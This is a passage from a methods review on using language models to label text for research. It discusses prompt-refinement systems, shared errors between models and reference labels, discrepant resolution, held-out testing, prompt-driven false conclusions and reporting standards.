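Grouping makes a single misclick less likely to produce a rule. However, the method requires exactly one explanation per group, and the two-puffs example, "Day 12" and "Slipped again, ugh" would all be in the same group despite their different causes. A rule that covered all three, such as "Answer yes if the writer refers to smoking, even indirectly", would be much too broad.

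Dunivin and colleagues kept the original prompt and added a second pass. For each Apache email that GPT-4o had marked positive, GPT-4o reread the email and the reasons for the label in a new request, then confirmed or overturned the label. The instructions described the two kinds of error the researcher had found in an earlier audit: misapplied definitions and debates about a criterion. The label was supposed to stand if any of the reasons for it held up.

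For the four labels treated this way, F1 rose by between 0.04 and 0.25. The label for mentors' engagement improved most, from 0.55 to 0.79. However, about a fifth of the positives that the critic rejected for this label were valid, and for compliance with policy it missed 42% of the invalid positives. The final scores are based partly on emails that the researcher had used to identify the errors, so the gains on new emails may be smaller.

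The second pass checks only positive labels. This saved 85% of the requests, but it can't recover relapses like the two puffs, which the model marked "no". It also isn't given the reference labels, so it can't find mistakes in them. The team corrected those labels after reading through the errors itself.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ANT-OR, a system in which three models label each item and a fourth chooses between their answers. When the final answer is wrong, a model contrasts the item with two similar ones that the system got right and writes down what distinguishes them. Suppose the smoking model wrongly answers yes to "Two puffs on the inhaler and the craving passed." Comparing it with "Had two puffs last night" shows that what the writer puffed on matters more than the word "puff".

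ANT-OR keeps such a rule only if similar errors have produced it at least twice, which should stop many patches like the one about bets. Another step attributes the error to one of the four models and revises that model's prompt. This step also receives individual errors, so it could still add such a patch. If the revision doesn't improve results on the current batch, ANT-OR restores the old prompt.

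The researchers tested it on seven datasets with five human labels per item, and counted an answer as correct if it matched at least two. ANT-OR averaged 74.7%, compared with 70.2% for the best alternative and 88.9% for individual people judged against the other four. On the four text datasets, leaving out the similar correct examples lowered the average from 71.8% to 69.5%.

The five labels may protect the prompt from labeling mistakes better than the diagnosis does. If one person out of five misclicks on "Day 12", the model's "no" still matches the other four labels, and nothing triggers a revision. If people split three to two on "Slipped again, ugh", either answer counts as correct. But when four or five people make the same mistake, ANT-OR looks for the model responsible, because the labels aren't among the possible causes it checks.

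Kuiper's *Iterative Prompt Refinement via Knowledge Alignment* introduces IMAPR, a method for screening medical studies. IMAPR collects the most evidence about each error, recording the model's confidence, its stated reason and the words it cites from the text. A "knowledge alignment" check then compares those words with the researcher's criteria for including a study. If the criteria require a placebo and the model accepts a study without citing anything about one, the check shows that the model skipped that criterion. One of the resulting prompts included an instruction to look for "sham treatment" when an abstract didn't mention a placebo.

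Kuiper tested IMAPR on 5,730 abstracts from a review of migraine trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, IMAPR raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant studies) from 0.44 to 0.58, while the best rival method reached 0.54. GPT-4o started at 0.66 and did not improve. Without the alignment check, macro-F1 stayed the same, but the share of relevant studies that the model found fell from 96% to 86% and varied widely between runs.

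All this evidence is used to decide how to change the prompt. During training, any mismatch with the reference counts as the model's error, and each rewrite uses the details of only the most recent mismatch. Kuiper avoided some label errors by using the review's final decisions instead of the noisier ones from initial screening. But reviewers made those decisions after reading the full papers, so some of the deciding facts may be missing from the abstracts, and no prompt could recover them. IMAPR accepts a new prompt if it improves macro-F1 on the last 50 abstracts without increasing the number of relevant studies missed. Only about 3% of the abstracts were relevant, so the check for missed studies typically depends on just one or two.

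### What is left for people to decide

| Method | Can it conclude that a label is wrong? | Can it conclude that no prompt will help? | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No, but it can skip an item with unreliable marks | Provisionally, by skipping the item | Why the item keeps failing |
| *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* | No | No, it only stops when a revision fails | Whether the group has one cause and the new rule is what the team meant |
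| Dunivin and colleagues | No | No, it corrects the model's labels instead | What kinds of error occur, and which reference labels to change |
| Ke and colleagues | No, but one stray label in five does no harm | No, it only undoes failed revisions | Whether most labellers shared a mistake |
| Kuiper | No | No | What to do with uncertain cases, which Kuiper suggests sending to people |

A team could add the missing options by asking the critic, before any rewriting, to attribute each disagreement to a fault in the prompt, a wrong label, a misreading or an ambiguous text, and to quote the words that support its choice. Only faults in the prompt would go on to the rewriting step. For "Day 12", the quotation "still haven't touched one" would let a person confirm the label error in seconds.

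The critic's choice can't be final, because a model that misreads a message will probably misdiagnose the disagreement too. If it misreads "He owes me ten bucks" to mean that the brother won the bet, it will report the correct label as an error. A person therefore has to approve every change to a reference label. The team should also approve each new rule, since only its members know whether they meant "slipped" to count as smoking.

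## What a rise in agreement does and does not show

Agreement usually rises after a team revises its prompt and corrects its labels. The model may be labelling more texts correctly, but agreement also rises if the model starts to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference labels, if the team changes labels to match the model, or if the team tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scored highest by chance.

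### Shared mistakes

Cheng and colleagues derived a formula for how the score relates to the truth:

observed agreement = a × true accuracy + b + J.

True accuracy is the share of items that the model labels correctly, which nobody can observe directly. If e is the share of reference labels that are wrong and K is the number of possible labels, then

a = 1 − e − e/(K − 1) and b = e/(K − 1).

Together, a and b give the agreement we would expect if the model and the reference made their mistakes independently. The two would match whenever both were right, and occasionally when both made the same mistake. J is how much more often they choose the same label than independent mistakes would produce.

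The formula assumes that the reference is equally likely to be wrong whatever the right label is, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other labels. This is doubtful for the smoking team, because someone skimming a long post is much more likely to miss a relapse than to invent one. The formula also assumes that the reference labels don't depend on the prompt or model being tested. That is true if the labellers never see the model's answers, but not once a team revises its labels after reading the cases where the model disagreed, as Hein's team did with the kidney reports.

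In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no messages, the model gets 100 wrong and the reference 50, so e is 0.05, a is 0.9 and b is 0.05. If the mistakes are independent, five messages are wrong in both. If some messages mislead people and models alike, that number might be 30.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the model wrong | 95 | 70 |
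| Only the reference wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| **Observed agreement** | 86% | 91% |
| **J** | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Measured accuracy after correcting the disagreements** | 90.5% | 93% |
| **True accuracy** | 90% | 90% |

If the mistakes are independent, the formula gives an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.86. The 25 extra shared mistakes raise agreement by five points because each one removes two disagreements, one where only the model was wrong and one where only the reference was.

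When a team compares two prompts against the same reference, b cancels out:

change in agreement = a × change in true accuracy + change in J.

A revision that moved the model from the left column to the right would therefore raise agreement by five points without the model labelling any more messages correctly. If J were unchanged, the same gain would mean true accuracy had risen by about 5.6 points.

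Cheng and colleagues argue that J should change little when only the prompt changes, and that better prompts should, if anything, reduce shared mistakes. This is plausible for a prompt written from the codebook, but less so for one that a person or a model has revised against the labels for several rounds, because each round favors changes that increase agreement with the labels, even where the labels are wrong.

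### Correcting only the disagreements

Reviewing only the disagreements misses the messages that the model and the reference both got wrong. The measured accuracy in the table is therefore too high, by half a point when their mistakes are independent and by three points when they make the same mistakes.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this practice "discrepant resolution". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the other nine patients matches the new test in eight cases. Changing the older test's results in those eight cases raises agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they agreed on, and the new test's true accuracy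 was 96.4%, much closer to the original agreement figure than to the revised one.

Under this procedure, a disagreement can turn into an agreement, but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would raise the score. If the smoking team did this for the eight disagreements in its original table of 100 messages, agreement would rise from 92% to about 96%.

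Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, add that correction doesn't always move the score further from the truth. The smoking table shows both outcomes. With independent mistakes, correction moves the score from 86% to 90.5%, much closer to the true 90%. With shared mistakes, it moves the score from 91% to 93%, further from the truth. The team can't tell from the disagreements alone whether the mistakes are independent or shared.

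*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) corrected labels this way in a study of hallucinations, meaning claims in a summary that the source doesn't support. People adjudicated the items where a GPT or Gemini model disagreed with the dataset's label, and left the label unchanged where both models agreed with it. On one dataset, Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points to 96.2%. The adjudicators chose "hallucination" in 83% of that dataset's disputed cases, so the original labellers may often have missed hallucinations. If so, any hallucination that both models also missed still has the wrong label, and the models' answers on it still count as correct.

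The remedy is to check some of the agreements too. Suppose the team is in the right-hand column, draws 200 of its 910 agreements at random, and finds seven that are wrong. That is 3.5%, or about 32 of the 910. The model was also right in 20 of the disagreements, so its estimated accuracy is

(910 × 0.965 + 20) / 1,000 = 89.8%.

Seven errors in a sample of 200 are consistent with a true error rate between about 1.4% and 7.1%, which puts the model's accuracy between roughly 87% and 92%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 93% that the team would otherwise have reported. For the left-hand column, a sample of 200 would contain only about one error.

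Hawkins and colleagues derived these estimates and their margins of error for medical tests. In their invented example, 800 checks spread over the agreements and disagreements were about as precise as 1,450 checks on specimens that hadn't been sorted that way. For a rare label, it also makes sense to sample the "yes" and "no" agreements separately. In the original smoking table, 86 of the 92 agreements are "no", and any relapse that both the labeller and the model missed is among those 86.

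The reviewer should see the agreements and disagreements shuffled together, without labels, so that disputed messages don't stand out. The reviewer also has to know the intended rule better than the original labellers did. Someone who shares their misunderstanding will confirm the mistakes that the model and the labels have in common.

### Who wrote the reference labels

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of shared mistakes by comparing two sets of reference labels on six tasks. Three research assistants who had helped write the guidelines produced one set, and three newcomers who received the finished guidelines produced the other. The newcomers were also research assistants, though Cheng and colleagues call them crowdsourced workers.

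When sorting customer-service messages by intent, the guideline writers agreed with one another far more than the newcomers did (kappa 0.61 against 0.23). But all seven models agreed more with the newcomers than with the guideline writers, by 0.16 to 0.23. A team that chose the reference labels that gave the highest model score would have picked the less reliable set.

Cheng and colleagues think that the models and the newcomers were making the same mistakes because both lacked the guideline writers' unwritten rules. They inferred this without an independent ground truth to check it against. Alternatively, the models and newcomers may often have followed the guidelines as written while the guideline writers applied a private version, in which case many of the supposed mistakes would be faults in the guidelines' wording. The newcomers' low kappa suggests that they had no single consistent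 reading, but someone would have to read the messages to find out.

By contrast, when the task was to decide whether a product description conveyed a sense of connectedness, every model agreed more with the guideline writers, by 0.14 to 0.22. On the other four tasks, the choice of reference labels made little difference. *Whose Gold?* (2026) takes the same approach to models that judge other models' output, scoring them against each group of annotators separately.

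Models with a kappa of at least 0.5 nearly always agreed at least as well with the guideline writers as with the newcomers. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest 0.5 as a level above which shared mistakes matter little. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. In the 1,000-message example with shared mistakes, kappa would be about 0.82 if the two labels were equally common, yet agreement would still be five points higher than if the mistakes were independent.

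### Lucky prompts and held-out messages

A prompt can also score well because it happens to suit the development set. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts that would each agree with the reference on 85% of messages in the long run. On a development set of 100 messages, some will score higher by luck. If the prompts made their errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 91% on average. Real prompts fail on many of the same messages, so the effect is usually smaller, but the best prompt's score still tends to be higher than its long-run agreement.

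Revising a prompt after reading its errors makes this worse, because the new rules come from those particular messages. Fang and colleagues recommend three stages: Explore, Select and Evaluate. The smoking team could read errors and draft prompts on one set of messages, choose between the drafts on another, and test only the winner on the held-out set. If the team then revises the prompt because of the held-out result, those messages become development data, and the next test needs new ones.

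Fang and colleagues also advise setting a target for agreement before labelling starts, based on what the labels are for. The team stops revising the prompt once it reaches the target, which limits how closely the prompt can fit the development set. The target should apply to the held-out score, because a prompt's first score above 90% on the development set is likely to be partly luck. It also helps to limit the number of rounds, because errors in the reference labels may make the target unreachable.

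A held-out set doesn't protect against shared mistakes. If the same people labelled both sets, they probably misunderstood the same rules in both, and a prompt tuned to match their labels can score well on the held-out messages by repeating their mistakes.

Agreement also depends on the mix of messages. In the original smoking table, the model matches 60% of the messages that people marked yes and about 96% of those they marked no. If only 5% of the held-out messages were yes instead of 10%, agreement would rise from 92% to nearly 94% with no change in the prompt or the model. A comparison of old and new prompts therefore needs to use the same messages for both.

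This also allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose the old prompt matches the reference on 172 of 200 held-out messages (86%) and the new one on 182 (91%). Messages that both prompts get right or both get wrong don't help determine which prompt is better. If the new prompt fixed 14 messages and broke four, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it fixed 24 and broke 14, the net gain would still be ten messages, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. This calculation, McNemar's test, requires the result for every message, not just the two totals.

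To compare more than two models or prompts, Cheng and colleagues use a regression that predicts whether each label matches the reference and allows for the repeated use of the same texts. They call two models equivalent if the test finds no significant difference. This standard is too generous, because a small sample can easily hide a real gap. By this standard, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was equivalent to GPT-4o at sorting customer messages by intent, although their kappas with the guideline writers were 0.187 and 0.335, respectively. The regression counts only exact matches, while kappa gives partial credit, so the two measures can differ. It is still safer to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and check that the data rule out anything worse, as Passweg's team did with its five-point margin.

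### When the labels changed along with the prompt

If the team has revised both its prompt and its labels, it should score both prompts on both sets of labels. Here are some invented results:

| | Original labels | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 86% | 90% |
| **New prompt** | 88% | 93% |

Agreement rose from 86% to 93% when both the prompt and the labels changed. Changing only the labels raised it by four percentage points. Changing only the prompt raised it by two points on the original labels and three on the revised ones. Reporting only the overall rise as the effect of the new prompt would therefore overstate that effect.

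Which column to trust depends on why the labels changed. If the team only fixed mistakes under the same rule, the revised labels should be the better measure, provided someone also checked the cases where the model and the original labels agreed. If the team changed the rule, for instance by deciding that vaping counts, the original labels no longer describe the task. The revised column then shows how well each prompt does the new task, and the old prompt scores low there partly because it was written for the old rule.

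The revised labels also must not favour either prompt. If people review only the messages on which the new prompt disagreed with the reference, they will correct wrong labels that counted against the new prompt but miss those that counted against only the old one. Reviewers can avoid this by relabelling the whole held-out set under the final rule without seeing either prompt's answers.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares an AI judge called JEV with GPT-6. A person adjudicated the items on which either judge disagreed with the benchmark's label, and the paper reports the judges' accuracy before and after replacing those labels. It rightly describes the corrected figure as "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". The corrections still shifted the comparison in GPT-6's favour by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points on two of the tests.

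### Better labels and worse conclusions

Even a real gain in accuracy can make a study's conclusion worse. Suppose the smoking team wants to know whether people who use nicotine inhalers relapse more often than people who use patches. It has 500 messages from each group, and 50 in each report a relapse, so the relapse rates are equal. With the old prompt, the model misses ten relapses in each group and wrongly labels ten other messages as relapses. It labels 96% of the messages correctly and counts 50 relapses in each group, the correct total.

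With the new prompt, the model is right 97% of the time, but all 30 of its errors count puffs on an inhaler as a relapse. The team now counts 80 relapses among inhaler users and 50 among patch users, a statistically significant difference, even though both groups actually had 50.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would draw wrong conclusions from model labels. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. A model's conclusion counted as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't,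 failed to show one that they did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Missed differences were more common than false ones. Even models with F1 scores above 0.93 led to wrong conclusions more than half the time on some tasks.

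A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. General features of the prompt, such as whether it included examples, explained almost none of the variation in errors. No style of prompt was therefore reliably safe, but a small rewording could still change an individual result.

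The 31% figure partly depends on the quality of the human labels, which Baumann and colleagues treated as the truth after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. Errors were most common near the usual threshold for significance, a p-value of 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's would count as opposite conclusions, although the evidence is nearly the same. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, and newer models probably do better. But scale alone brought only modest gains, with the error rate falling from 36.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 31.6% for one with 70 billion.

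In the same study, using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% or more for uncorrected model labels. Statistical methods that use a human sample to correct for the model's errors could reduce false positives to about 5%, but they missed many more real differences.

Two studies from 2026 support the point that the direction of a model's errors matters as well as their number. *Benchmark Illusion* re-estimated the effect of a reading programme on pupils' essays using scores from eight models, and the estimate varied substantially with the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small open models on social media posts. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive posts, and Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of harmless posts in a hate-speech task. None of the four prompting styles tested fixed the problem for every model. An overall score can hide such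 errors, so the FDA recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative cases. For the original smoking table, that means reporting the 60% and 96% as well as the overall 92%.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a defence against choosing a prompt because of the result it gives. Researchers publish their prompt, settings and analysis plan, then run the final analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt to that model.

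They tested this with two questions whose answers were known: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the second of two food diaries listed fewer calories (half the time). Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, about 73% of the false results disappeared on the next model. In the preregistered test, six out of seven disappeared.

Some of those false results were probably due to chance and would have faded on any rerun. In the diary task, a result counted as false if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. With only 100 pairs, a model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. A practical drawback of the method is that the next model may apply the codebook less well. The method also doesn't address mistakes that models share, since the same texts can mislead both the old model and the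 new one.

### What to publish

Many published studies leave out information that readers need to judge an agreement score. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined all 27 papers it found in eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, covering 50 tasks. For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation at all. For nine, researchers had refined the prompt against reference data by informal trial and error. Several papers didn't report how well their human annotators agreed with one another. One validation sample had 50 posts out of 68,000.

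A study that revised its prompt or labels should publish at least the following:

- **Prompts.** Every version the team tried, with the exact model, settings and date, and the reason for each change. A reader needs to know whether the final prompt was the second or the fortieth.
- **Reference labels.** Who made them, whether those people helped write the codebook, how well they agreed, and whether they saw the model's answers.
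- **Label changes.** The old label, the new one and the reason for each change, along with whether the reviewer knew what the model had said.
- **Counts by cause.** How many of the reviewed disagreements were wording failures, label errors, misreadings and ambiguous cases, how many nobody reviewed, and how many agreements the team checked.
- **Scores.** The full table of model labels against reference labels for the old and new prompts, on both the original and the revised labels, using held-out items.
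- **Conclusions.** The study's main result under several reasonable prompts and models, not just the chosen one.

The last item takes little work because the team already has the code and needs no new human labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) suggests measuring how consistent a model's labels are across prompts that mean the same thing, and found that the labels varied significantly on tasks requiring interpretation. If the smoking team finds a difference between inhalers and patches when the prompt says "any smoking, even one puff" but not when it says "any smoking at all, however little", readers should know that before they rely on the result.
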